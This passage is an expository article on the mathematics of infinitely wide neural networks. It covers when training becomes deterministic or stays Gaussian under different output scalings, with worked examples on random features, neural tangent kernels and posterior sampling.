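# When the training of an infinitely wide neural network becomes deterministic and when it stays Gaussian

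## The model, the two limit theorems and the sources of randomness

A neural network is a function with many parameters, which training adjusts to fit a set of examples. The parameters start at random values, so two training runs on the same data generally produce different functions. Infinite-width theory studies how this randomness changes as the network's layers get wider. In some set-ups, the runs converge to a single deterministic path. In others, the runs differ however wide the network is, but their differences follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution that one can compute in advance. The outcome depends on the powers of the width that set the size of the initial parameters, the number that divides the output, the size of the training steps and the amount of added noise.

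No real network is infinitely wide. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defends the idealisation by comparing it to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes real parcels of gas accurately.

### The two-layer network and its training

Most of the theory concerns the smallest network that has a hidden layer. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one number:

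g(x) = N^(−γ) Σ c_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron i computes the weighted sum w_i·x of the input x using its input weights w_i, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ (such as tanh), and multiplies the result by its output weight c_i. The value σ(w_i·x) is the neuron's feature. N is the width. The output exponent γ sets the divisor, which is √N when γ = 1/2 and N when γ = 1. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, use this formula for the whole range between these two values. They draw each neuron's starting parameters (c_i, w_i) independently from a common distribution μ₀, under which c_i has mean zero and is independent of w_i.

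Training uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct answer, and tries to make the squared error ½(y − g(x))² small on average. Gradient descent computes how the average error changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little way downhill; the learning rate α sets how far. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with one randomly chosen pair at a time, or with a small random group of pairs, a mini-batch. For a single pair the step is

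c_i ← c_i + α N^(−γ) (y − g(x)) σ(w_i·x)

w_i ← w_i + α N^(−γ) (y − g(x)) c_i σ′(w_i·x) x

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The divisor N^γ turns up again in the step, so a larger γ slows each neuron down as well as shrinking the output, and the learning rate often has to change with N to compensate. Also, the error y − g(x) is the same number for every neuron. Neurons have no other way of influencing one another.

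Swapping two neurons leaves g unchanged, so their labels carry no information. What matters is how many neurons sit where in the space of possible (c, w), and the empirical measure ν records exactly this: it is the distribution that puts weight 1/N on the current parameters of each neuron. One can picture it as a histogram of the neurons. The output then becomes

g(x) = N^(1−γ) × (the average of c σ(w·x) over ν).

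At γ = 1 the output is a plain average over the histogram. At γ = 1/2 it is that average multiplied by √N.

### Dividing by N and dividing by √N

Two theorems of probability describe the sum of N independent terms with the same distribution when N is large. By the law of large numbers, as stated in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, if the terms have a finite mean m, the sum divided by N converges in probability to m. The central limit theorem describes the sum's deviation from Nm. If the terms also have a finite variance s², this deviation divided by s√N has a distribution that approaches the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, even if the individual terms are not Gaussian.

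Coin tosses show the difference. Each toss counts +1 for heads and −1 for tails. With a fair coin the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the sum of N tosses is typically about √N in size. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has mean 0.1 and almost the same variance. The table gives the centre and the typical spread (one standard deviation) of the rescaled sums.

| N | Fair coin, sum/N | Fair coin, sum/√N | Biased coin, sum/N | Biased coin, sum/√N |
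| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 1 | 0.1 ± 0.01 | 10 ± 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.001 | 0 ± 1 | 0.1 ± 0.001 | 100 ± 1 |

The sum divided by N always converges to the mean. Dividing by √N instead gives a stable random quantity for the fair coin, but for the biased coin the centre of the distribution grows as 0.1·√N. Central-limit scaling therefore works only if the mean of the terms is zero or shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

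An untrained network is such a sum, with c_i σ(w_i·x) in the place of the i-th toss. The terms have mean zero because c_i does. Yu and Spiliopoulos record the consequence for every γ at once: N^(γ−1/2) g(x) converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ²(x), the average of c²σ(w·x)² under μ₀. At γ = 1/2 the initial output is thus Gaussian with standard deviation τ at any large width. With 10,000 neurons the standard deviation falls to a tenth of τ at γ = 3/4 and to a hundredth of τ at γ = 1. On several inputs together the outputs form a Gaussian vector, whose entries are correlated because the same neurons produce all of them. (In deep networks the argument goes through layer by layer, as Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain.)

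If the output weights had a non-zero mean, the network at γ = 1/2 would generally start with an output of order √N, like the biased coin. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos therefore assume mean-zero starting values in *Scaling Limits of Neural Networks with the Xavier Initialization* (2019), where "Xavier initialization" is their name for the 1/√N scaling. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), the first of two papers on the 1/N scaling, they don't need a zero mean, only bounds on how often very large starting values occur.

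The two theorems involve two notions of convergence. A sequence of random quantities converges in probability to a limit if the chance that it lies further from the limit than any given tolerance goes to zero. It converges in distribution if the probabilities of its values approach those of the limit. Convergence in distribution is weaker because, as Queen's University's *Convergence and Limit Theorems* stresses, it concerns only the closeness of the distributions. For example, a fair toss X, equal to 1 or −1, has the same distribution as its opposite −X, but the two always lie 2 apart. Likewise, a Gaussian limit for the output means that the distribution of outputs over many wide networks approaches a known bell curve, but one network's output need not settle on a value as neurons are added. When the limit is a constant, the two notions are equivalent, because convergence in distribution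 then requires the probability to concentrate around that constant. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use this fact to turn convergence in distribution into convergence in probability.

### Three sources of randomness

Randomness in training can come from the initial parameters, the choice and order of training samples, and noise added deliberately. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022), in *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, study a training procedure with all three. The neurons' initial parameters are drawn independently. Each step uses a new random mini-batch and adds separate Gaussian noise of size N^(−β) to each neuron, where β is the noise exponent. The network's output is scaled by 1/N.

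The three sources of randomness average out in different ways. The initial draw happens once and is independent from neuron to neuron, so a sum over many neurons averages it directly. The added noise is also independent across neurons, but it is drawn again at every step and can build up. All neurons see the same sample at each step, so sampling noise averages out over time rather than across neurons, even in an infinitely wide network. If each of N steps moves the output by about 1/N, with an independent random error of the same order, the errors add up to about √N × 1/N = 1/√N and vanish as the network widens. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove for the 1/√N network that the mean square of the accumulated sampling error is at most a constant divided by N.

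Added noise is a poor substitute for sampling noise in other ways too. Huang and Deng point out that added noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise of stochastic gradient descent depends on the data and is stronger in some directions than in others.

Without mini-batches or added noise, the initial draw is the only source of randomness. Gradient descent on the full dataset is then deterministic at any width once the starting values are known. A "deterministic limit" is the stronger claim that different starting draws lead to the same result as the width goes to infinity.

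### The output, one neuron and the whole population

"Deterministic" and "Gaussian" can describe the output, the path of a single neuron, or the empirical measure, and one of these may be deterministic while another is not.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that at γ = 1 the empirical measure and the network's output converge in probability to a deterministic evolution, although the initialization and the sequence of samples are both random. Descours and colleagues extend this to mini-batches of any size and to added noise with β > 1/2. In the limit, a single neuron's path is still random, but only through its starting point, because the deterministic evolution of the whole population determines how it moves from there. The neurons in any fixed group become independent of each other as N grows, a property called propagation of chaos.

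At γ = 1/2, the output remains random because its limit starts from a Gaussian value, yet Sirignano and Spiliopoulos find that the empirical measure also converges to a deterministic limit here, which is the initial distribution μ₀ throughout training. The formula g(x) = N^(1−γ) × (average over ν) explains how both can hold. The empirical measure of a finite network differs from its limit by about 1/√N. At γ = 1/2 the prefactor is √N, which magnifies this difference to order one, while at γ = 1 the prefactor is 1 and the difference vanishes as N grows. For γ strictly between these values, N^(1−γ) grows too slowly to preserve the initial randomness, and Yu and Spiliopoulos obtain a deterministic output.

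"Gaussian" can also describe the difference between a finite network and its limit. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's second paper on the 1/N scaling, *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), proves a central limit theorem in which the difference between the empirical measure and its limit, multiplied by √N, becomes Gaussian as N grows. The same network therefore has a deterministic limit and Gaussian fluctuations around it. Whether the output is random does not determine whether the features move. The limiting measure stays at μ₀ both at γ = 1/2, where the output is random, and just above 1/2, where it is not.

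### What goes wrong after the first step

Both limit theorems require independent terms, but the neurons stop being independent after the first training step. That step changes each neuron's parameters in proportion to the same error, y − g(x), and g(x) depends on all the neurons. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos observe that these correlations make it unclear in advance whether the 1/√N network has a limit.

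A small example shows how much the correlations matter. Take γ = 1/2, a single training example with target y, features frozen at 1, and output weights that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability at the start. The initial output g is the sum of the weights divided by √N, so its standard deviation is 1. With a learning rate of 1/2, one gradient step adds (y − g)/(2√N) to each of the N output weights. Together these changes move the output by (y − g)/2, half-way to the target. The new output is (g + y)/2, which has standard deviation 1/2.

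Each output weight has barely changed, though, and still has a variance of almost exactly 1. Applying the central limit theorem to the new weights as if they were independent would give a standard deviation of 1, twice the true value. The true value is smaller because any two weights have a correlation of about −3/(4N). Training creates this correlation by lowering all the weights together when a network's tosses came out too high. With 10,000 neurons, the correlation is −0.000075 per pair, far too small to notice in any two neurons. But there are nearly 100 million ordered pairs, and together they lower the variance of the sum to about 2,500, compared with 10,000 if the weights were independent.

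At γ = 1, the common error correlates the neurons less, because the output of a very wide network is nearly the same in every run and the error is therefore nearly a fixed number. Adding a fixed number to every neuron does not correlate them, so the neurons become independent in the limit even though they interact throughout training.

The proofs therefore apply the classical theorems to the initial draw, where independence holds, and use other methods to follow the training from there. Descours and colleagues first write down an exact equation for how the empirical measure of a finite network changes. They then show that the possible paths are tight enough that any sequence of growing widths has a subsequence along which the paths converge, and that every such limit solves the same equation. That equation has only one solution, so the whole sequence converges to it.

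### Which quantity goes to infinity first

The width N, the dataset and the number of training steps can all grow, and the result can depend on the order in which they do. In most of the cases below, the dataset is fixed at M examples before N goes to infinity. The outputs on the training set are then always a list of M numbers, while the number of neurons per example grows without bound. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos take the limits in this order for γ = 1/2, as do Yu and Spiliopoulos for values above 1/2. The theorems for γ = 1 allow samples from a more general distribution, which includes a fixed dataset as the special case where each example has probability 1/M.

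The number of training steps is either constant or proportional to N. If one step changes the output by order one, as in the calculation above, a constant number of steps is enough to change it noticeably. If one step changes it by only about 1/N, training needs a multiple of N steps, so it is natural to measure time as t = k/N, where k is the number of steps. A network of 10,000 neurons reaches t = 3 after 30,000 steps. With 1,000 training examples, each has then been used about 30 times. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos conclude that, in practice, the number of neurons and the number of steps should be of the same order.

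The time horizon also stays fixed as N grows. Results about the end of training, such as convergence to zero training error, hold when N goes to infinity first and then t. By themselves, they don't guarantee anything about a network of given width N trained for, say, N² steps.

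## Fixed random features with a trained output layer

Training is easiest to follow when only the output weights c_i change. The input weights w_i keep their random starting values, so neuron i computes a fixed random feature σ(w_i·x), and the output is linear in the c_i. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that fitting such a network with squared loss is exactly a least-squares problem. This problem has a closed-form solution at every width N and every training time, so one can take N to infinity in that solution without separately treating the correlations that training creates between neurons.

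### How much training each scaling needs

Suppose there are M training inputs. Write Y for the list of their M targets and f for the list of the network's M outputs. Let Φ be the matrix of feature values, with one row per input and one column per neuron, so that f = N^(−γ) Φc. One step of gradient descent on the total squared error ½‖f − Y‖² changes the output weights by

Δc = −α N^(−γ) Φᵀ(f − Y)

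and multiplying both sides by N^(−γ) Φ gives the change in the outputs:

Δf = −α N^(1−2γ) K̂ (f − Y), where K̂ = ΦΦᵀ/N.

Each entry of the M × M matrix K̂ is the average, over the N neurons, of the product of a neuron's feature values on two training inputs. K̂ is the network's tangent kernel because it determines how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. It stays constant during training because the features do. Since the neurons' input weights are independent, K̂ converges by the law of large numbers to a fixed matrix K of expected products as N grows, with an error of about 1/√N in each entry.

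The factor N^(1−2γ) slows training down when γ is above 1/2. For small steps, the outputs depend on the learning rate α and the number of steps k only through the training time

t = α k N^(1−2γ).

For training to change the output by order one at every width, the learning rate times the number of steps must therefore scale as N^(2γ−1). Each output weight then moves by about N^(γ−1). The orders of magnitude for 10,000 neurons are as follows.

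| γ | Factor N^(1−2γ) | Learning rate × steps for t = 1 | Typical change in one output weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3/4 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 |

A network that breaks this rule can look deterministic just because its training has hardly begun. At γ = 1 and N = 10,000, a product of 1 gives a training time of only 0.0001, so the output of every run is still close to zero.

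With full-batch gradient descent, it makes little difference how one divides the product between the learning rate and the number of steps, as long as the outputs don't overshoot and diverge. They converge if α N^(1−2γ) times the largest eigenvalue of K̂ is below 2. With one random example per step, many small steps are better because they average out the sampling noise. Yu and Spiliopoulos take Nt steps with a learning rate proportional to N^(−2(1−γ)), so the product again grows as N^(2γ−1).

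### The exact solution

In the limit of small steps, the outputs on the training set follow the linear equation df/dt = −K̂(f − Y). Its solution is

f_t = Y + exp(−K̂t)(f_0 − Y).

The matrix exponential acts separately on each component of the error f − Y along the eigenvectors of K̂. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the component along it shrinks by the factor e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue, so patterns with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. For steps of finite size, the power (I − α N^(1−2γ) K̂)^k replaces the exponential.

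A new input x* has no target, but its output moves too, because it uses the same output weights. Let k̂ be the list of kernel values between x* and the M training inputs. The output at x* changes at the rate −k̂ᵀ(f_t − Y). Inserting the solution for f_t and integrating over time gives

f_t(x*) = f_0(x*) + k̂ᵀ K̂⁻¹ (I − exp(−K̂t)) (Y − f_0).

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula for the trained last layer of a network of any depth. The formula requires K̂ to be invertible, which is possible only if there are at least as many neurons as training examples.

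### The Gaussian limit and the deterministic limit

For given data, the solution contains two random quantities, the kernel K̂ and the initial output f_0. The kernel converges to the constant K for any output exponent γ. The initial output has size N^(1/2−γ), so it vanishes as N grows only if γ > 1/2.

At γ = 1/2, the limit of f_0 is Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance Σ_0, which equals s²K if the starting output weights have variance s². The solution is linear in f_0, and a linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian. The outputs on the training set therefore have, in the limit,

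mean (I − e^(−Kt)) Y and covariance e^(−Kt) Σ_0 e^(−Kt).

For γ above 1/2, f_0 converges to zero and the outputs converge in probability to (I − e^(−Kt)) Y, which is the mean of the Gaussian limit. On the training set, both limits approach the targets Y as t grows, so the Gaussian's spread shrinks to zero. On new inputs, some spread remains however long training lasts.

The features stay fixed in both cases, so a deterministic output is not evidence that a network has learned features. Researchers often associate the 1/N scaling with feature learning because, as Simon and colleagues explain, dividing the last layer by the width instead of its square root makes the initial function zero, and the weights must change more to compensate. With fixed features, only the output weights can compensate. They move by order one at γ = 1, compared with 1/√N at γ = 1/2, but the kernel is still K and the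 network still fits the data with its initial features.

The individual output weights also stay random. In the limit at γ = 1, each c_i equals its random starting value plus a shift that depends only on w_i.

### A worked example

The following figures are an illustrative calculation, not measurements from a published experiment. There is one training input, with target 1, and its scale is such that w_i·x has a standard normal distribution. The activation is √2 times the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The squared feature then has mean 1, so K = 1. The output weights start with mean 0 and variance 1. After a training time of t = 1 the output is

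f_1 = 1 − e^(−K̂)(1 − f_0),

and its limiting mean is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632.

A finite network deviates from this value for two reasons. First, its initial output has a standard deviation of N^(1/2−γ), which training multiplies by e^(−1) = 0.368. Second, the kernel varies from one draw of the features to the next. The squared feature has variance 5, so K̂ has a standard deviation of √(5/N), which is 0.22 for 100 neurons. A small change in K̂ changes the output by 0.368 times as much, so this variation gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.082. The two contributions are uncorrelated because the output weights have mean zero and are independent of the features, so their variances add.

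| N | γ | Spread from the initial output | Spread from the kernel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.377 |
| 100 | 3/4 | 0.116 | 0.082 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 1/2 | 0.368 | 0.0082 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 3/4 | 0.037 | 0.0082 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0037 | 0.0082 | 0.0090 |

At γ = 1/2, the total spread hardly changes between 100 and 10,000 neurons, and almost all of it comes from the initial output. At γ = 3/4, the initial output is still the larger contribution, but it shrinks as N^(−1/4). At γ = 1, both contributions shrink as 1/√N, and the kernel's contribution is more than twice the initial output's. Counting only the initial output would then give a spread of 0.037 for 100 neurons, while the true value is about 0.090.

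The learning-rate rule applies here too. With a learning rate of 0.01, the network of 100 neurons reaches t = 1 after 100 steps at γ = 1/2, 1,000 steps at γ = 3/4 and 10,000 steps at γ = 1. After 100 steps, the mean output of the γ = 1 network would be about 0.01.

### Starting from an output of exactly zero

The Gaussian limit at γ = 1/2 depends on both the initialisation and the scaling. In the formula of Lee and colleagues, the random part of the prediction is linear in the initial outputs. If the initial outputs are zero, the random part vanishes and the output converges to the deterministic curve (I − e^(−Kt)) Y, even with the 1/√N scaling.

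The simplest way to make the initial output zero is to start all output weights at zero. Another is to pair neurons that have the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that their contributions cancel. A third is to subtract the network's initial output from all its later outputs. All three methods work for every input, including inputs outside the training set.

None of them removes the randomness of the kernel. In the worked example with 100 neurons, starting the output weights at zero reduces the spread at γ = 1/2 from 0.377 to 0.082. Pairing reduces it only to about 0.12, because 100 paired neurons give only 50 different features.

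A penalty on the size of the output weights has a similar effect, but gradually. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) studies random features with the 1/√N prefactor, Gaussian starting weights and such a penalty. The penalty adds a positive constant δ to every eigenvalue in the training equation. The influence of the starting weights therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−δt) in every direction, including directions that the training data do not affect. The final weights solve a regularised least-squares problem and do not depend on the starting weights.

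### Why training from a random start samples a posterior

Without a penalty, the spread that remains on new inputs at γ = 1/2 has a precise statistical meaning. An infinitely wide untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. In Bayesian statistics one can take this process as a prior, a distribution that expresses what one expects of the unknown function before seeing data. Conditioning the prior on the training data gives the posterior. If the data contain no noise, the posterior at a new input x* is Gaussian, with

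mean kᵀK⁻¹Y and variance K(x*, x*) − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where k lists the limiting kernel values between x* and the training inputs, and the starting output weights have variance 1.

Gradient descent on the output layer produces exactly this distribution. To see why, split the initial output at x* into two parts:

f_0(x*) = kᵀK⁻¹f_0 + r(x*).

The first part is the best linear prediction of f_0(x*) from the initial outputs on the training set. The remainder r(x*) is uncorrelated with those outputs, and for Gaussian variables this means that it is independent of them. At the end of training, the formula for new inputs gives

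f_∞(x*) = kᵀK⁻¹Y + r(x*).

Training replaces f_0 with Y in the first part and leaves the remainder unchanged. Conditioning on the function taking the values Y at the training inputs has the same effect, since the predictable part becomes kᵀK⁻¹Y and the independent remainder keeps its distribution.

Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the M rows of Φ to the output weights c, so c can move in at most M independent directions. With 10,000 neurons and 100 training examples, the components of c in at least 9,900 orthogonal directions keep their random starting values. These components affect the network's outputs on other inputs but not on the training examples.

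In the worked example, a second input of the same length, at an angle of 60 degrees to the training input, has a kernel value of 0.609 with it. After full training, every very wide network returns 1 on the training input. At γ = 1/2, the outputs on the second input have mean 0.609 and standard deviation 0.79, down from 1 before training. At γ = 3/4 or γ = 1, the prior variance shrinks to zero, and all networks return the posterior mean, 0.609, with no information about its uncertainty.

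Matthews, Hron and colleagues called the method "sample-then-optimize" in a paper on Bayesian linear models at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Lee and colleagues apply it to wide networks and follow the output distribution through training. When only the last layer is trained, this distribution is Gaussian at every time t and moves from the prior to the posterior. The distributions in between are not generally posteriors for noisy data. For example, when training has removed half the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the trained outputs have variance λ/4 in that direction. A posterior with enough observation noise to give the same mean has variance λ/2.

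When the targets are noisy, the posterior mean contains the inverse of K plus the noise variance times the identity matrix (*Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators*, 2025). To draw a sample by training in this case, one adds a fresh random error to each target and penalises the squared distance of the output weights from their random starting values. Penalising their distance from zero instead would remove the randomness that the sample needs. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes a posterior draw of the weights as a prior draw plus a linear correction and shows that this is equivalent to sample-then-optimize. Computing the correction directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training outputs, which is a reason to use an iterative optimiser for large datasets.

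A practitioner can therefore train many networks from independent initializations and use the spread of their predictions to estimate the posterior uncertainty. According to *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022), this works only when the last layer alone is trained, because the ensemble no longer follows the posterior if the hidden weights are trained too.

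Adding noise during training is another way to obtain a posterior. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, start all output weights at zero, penalise their size and continuously add independent Gaussian noise, a procedure known as Langevin training. After a long time, the weights follow the posterior for noisy targets. The randomness of the final output comes from the added noise, not from the starting weights.

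### When the data grow with the width

All the limits so far keep the number of training examples M fixed while N grows. If M grows in proportion to N, each entry of K̂ still converges to the matching entry of K, but the matrix as a whole does not, because the small errors in its M² entries add up.

The eigenvalues show the size of the effect. Suppose the features are independent across inputs as well as neurons, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that K is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, the eigenvalues of K̂ spread over the interval from (1 − √(M/N))² to (1 + √(M/N))². With 100 neurons per example, they run from 0.81 to 1.21. With four neurons per example, they run from 0.25 to 2.25, and with one, from 0 to 4. The spread depends only on M/N, so widening the network does not reduce it if the dataset grows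 at the same rate. Since the error along an eigenvector decays as e^(−λt), small eigenvalues also prolong training. With 81 examples per 100 neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, and the slowest error pattern takes 100 times as long to decay as it would under K.

*Regularized Random Fourier Features and Finite Element Reconstruction for Operator Learning* (2025) proves that, for features made of random waves, the eigenvalues of K̂ cluster near 1 with high probability when the number of features far exceeds the number of examples. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) states that, for fixed data and fixed input dimension d, an infinitely wide random-feature model is exactly equivalent to regression with the kernel K. When d is also large, the finite model matches its kernel limit only as the ratio N/d goes to infinity.

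This can make predictions much worse. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) solves a model in which the target is a linear function of d independent inputs and each feature is a random linear combination of them. Width, dimension and number of examples grow in fixed proportion, and the targets contain no noise. The table gives the final test loss from the paper's formula when there are half as many examples as dimensions, divided by the loss of a network that always returns zero.

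| Neurons per example | Final test loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1 | diverges |
| 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| infinitely many | 0.5 |

The rise and fall of the loss around one neuron per example is an instance of "double descent". Even with ten neurons per example, the loss is 11% above its infinite-width value.

Much of this loss comes from differences between runs. Bordelon and Pehlevan separate a bias, which remains after averaging the predictions of many networks with independent features and datasets, from a variance, which this averaging removes. With two neurons per example, the bias accounts for 0.25 of the total loss of 1.0. Different draws of the features thus lead to noticeably different predictions at any width, even when the initial output is zero. With a fixed dataset, the effect of the feature draw would vanish as 1/√N.

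In the fixed-data limit, every error pattern on the training set decays steadily, but in the proportional regime the test loss can rise while the training loss falls. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to the matrix that governs the test error, which is the product of two random matrices, one from the features and one from the data. This product is not symmetric, so a step that reduces the training error can increase the test error. With one neuron per example and fewer examples than dimensions, the test loss eventually grows as the square root of training time. As the number of neurons per example goes to infinity, the feature matrix approaches the identity and the test loss falls steadily.

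Bodin and Macris calculate the whole time course of training for nonlinear features with noisy targets. They find that the peak in test error at one neuron per example takes time to develop and that the error passes through a minimum first, so stopping early avoids the highest errors. In very wide networks, they find two plateaus at widely separated times. Their derivation assumes without proof that certain averages over the random matrices concentrate, but their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

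Their test error follows a deterministic curve even though their predictions are random, because the law of large numbers still applies to quantities that average over many directions. Kramp and colleagues describe how this works during training by decomposing the difference between the network and the target into modes, one for each eigenvector of the kernel. As the numbers of features and examples grow, the test loss concentrates on its typical value because it sums over all the modes, but each individual mode continues to fluctuate. In their theory, a mode behaves as if independent Gaussian noise were driving it, and the noise has correlations over time that depend on the state of all the other modes together. The network learns modes with large eigenvalues first, and it learns all of them faster with more data.

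If every step uses fresh examples, the width limits what the network can learn, but the dataset does not. Bordelon and Pehlevan analyse this case for kernels whose eigenvalues fall off as a power law. Noise from the choice of examples is independent from step to step, and larger batches reduce it. The features stay the same, so the errors they cause are correlated across steps and more training does not average them out. The loss of an infinitely wide network falls as a power of the training time, while that of a finite network levels off at a value that only a larger width N can lower.

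## Output divided by the square root of width

If training also changes the input weights w_i, the output is no longer linear in the parameters, because each w_i is inside the activation function. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that, with γ = 1/2, an infinitely wide network still follows a linear equation, but with a different kernel from the one for fixed features. Their theorem covers one hidden layer, one random example per step and a fixed set of M training examples. The activation function must be bounded and have two continuous derivatives, which allows tanh but not ReLU. The starting output weights must lie in a bounded range.

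### Many small steps in a common direction

The learning rate is α/N and training takes Nt steps, so their product is αt at every width. The update rule multiplies the learning rate by a further 1/√N. Each parameter therefore changes by about N^(−3/2) per step and by about N^(−1/2) over all of training.

Training changes each of the N terms in the output by only about 1/√N, but these changes all reduce the same error, so they add up to about √N. The initial terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is also about √N. After division by √N, both the initial output and its change are of order one.

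To first order in the parameter changes, a step on the example (x_k, y_k) moves the output at x by

(α/N) (y_k − g(x_k)) Θ̂(x, x_k),

where Θ̂(x, x′) is the average over the neurons of

σ(w·x) σ(w·x′) + c² σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′) x·x′.

This is the tangent kernel when both layers learn. The first term comes from the output weights and is the kernel K̂ of the previous section, while the second comes from the input weights. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos bound the neglected higher-order terms by a multiple of N^(−3/2) per step, or N^(−1/2) in total. The choice of examples adds an error whose variance is of order 1/N. For 10,000 neurons, the orders of magnitude are:

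| Quantity | One step | N steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in one parameter | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Change in the output | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Sampling error in the output | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

### The limiting equation

Let h_t be the list of outputs on the M training inputs after Nt steps, and Y the list of targets. As N grows, the whole path of h_t converges in distribution to the solution of

dh_t = A(Y − h_t) dt, with h_0 = G.

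G is a Gaussian vector with mean zero. The matrix A is fixed and equals αΘ/M, where Θ contains the limiting values of Θ̂ on pairs of training inputs. The factor 1/M appears because each example is used in about one step out of M. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, introduced for networks of any depth in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018).

The initial output G is Gaussian by the central limit theorem, as for any untrained network at γ = 1/2. The kernel is an average over the neurons, with no factor of √N to magnify its fluctuations, so by the law of large numbers it converges to A, its expected value under μ₀. It barely changes during training because each neuron moves by only about 1/√N. The correlations that training creates between neurons persist in this limit. They act through the drift A(Y − h_t), which is how training reduces the variance of the output while hardly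 changing any individual weight.

Lee and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of parameters. They replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters, called the linearised network. This is a random-feature model whose features are the derivatives of the initial output with respect to each parameter. The exact solution for fixed features therefore applies, with Θ as the kernel that drives training.

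### Why wide networks keep disagreeing

The solution of the limiting equation is

h_t = Y + e^(−At)(G − Y).

Averaging over initialisations replaces G with zero and gives the deterministic curve (I − e^(−At))Y. This average also satisfies the equation for h_t, but only because that equation is linear. The average of solutions to a nonlinear equation does not generally solve the equation.

Individual networks deviate from the average. If two networks start from independent draws G and G′, the difference between their outputs is e^(−At)(G − G′), which depends on neither the targets nor the width. After any finite training time, the outputs of two infinitely wide networks still differ, and we can predict only the distribution of that difference.

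The earlier worked example had one training input with target 1, an activation of √2 times ReLU, and output weights of variance 1. (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's conditions exclude ReLU, but the kernel formula still applies.) Suppose the input weights are also trained, their initial entries are independent standard Gaussians, and the training input has length 1. The output weights and input weights then each contribute 1 to Θ, so Θ = 2. With α = 1, the outputs of infinitely wide networks at t = 1 have mean 1 − e^(−2) = 0.865 and standard deviation e^(−2) = 0.135. With only the output layer trained, the mean was 0.632 and the standard deviation was 0.368.

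At γ = 1/2, averaging the outputs of 100 independently initialised networks cuts the spread at t = 1 from 0.135 to 0.0135, whereas making one network 100 times wider leaves it at 0.135. If only the mean prediction is needed, one training run is enough with the "shifted network" method. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method, which removes the random initial function and can put a chosen function in its place.

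### When the spread disappears on the training set

Training removes the spread on the training inputs if A is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), because e^(−At) then goes to zero and every network converges to the targets. If A has a zero eigenvalue, the corresponding component of G never changes, so in general neither the training error nor the disagreement between networks vanishes.

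Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that A is positive definite for S-shaped activation functions, Gaussian input weights and distinct training inputs, with all output weights starting at zero. Starting the output weights at zero makes G zero, which removes the randomness the theorem describes. But A is also positive definite if the output weights are random and independent of the input weights, because they leave the first part of the kernel unchanged and add a second part with no negative eigenvalues.

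A can have a zero eigenvalue even when the training inputs are distinct. For example, a tanh network without biases (constants added inside the activation functions) always gives opposite outputs on x and −x, so it cannot fit a target of 1 on both, and A has a zero eigenvalue if both are training inputs. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) reviews a condition that rules this case out. It requires that the activation be analytic but not a polynomial, and that no training input be a multiple of another.

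In a ReLU network without biases, the difference g(x) − g(−x) is a linear function of x, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. A linear function of d numbers cannot match arbitrary values on more than d inputs. Accordingly, *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) shows that a tangent kernel fails to be strictly positive definite on a dataset with more than d pairs of opposite points on the unit sphere. Jacot and colleagues prove positive definiteness on the sphere for every non-polynomial activation that meets a mild smoothness condition, but their networks have biases, which break the symmetry between x and −x.

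### What remains on new inputs

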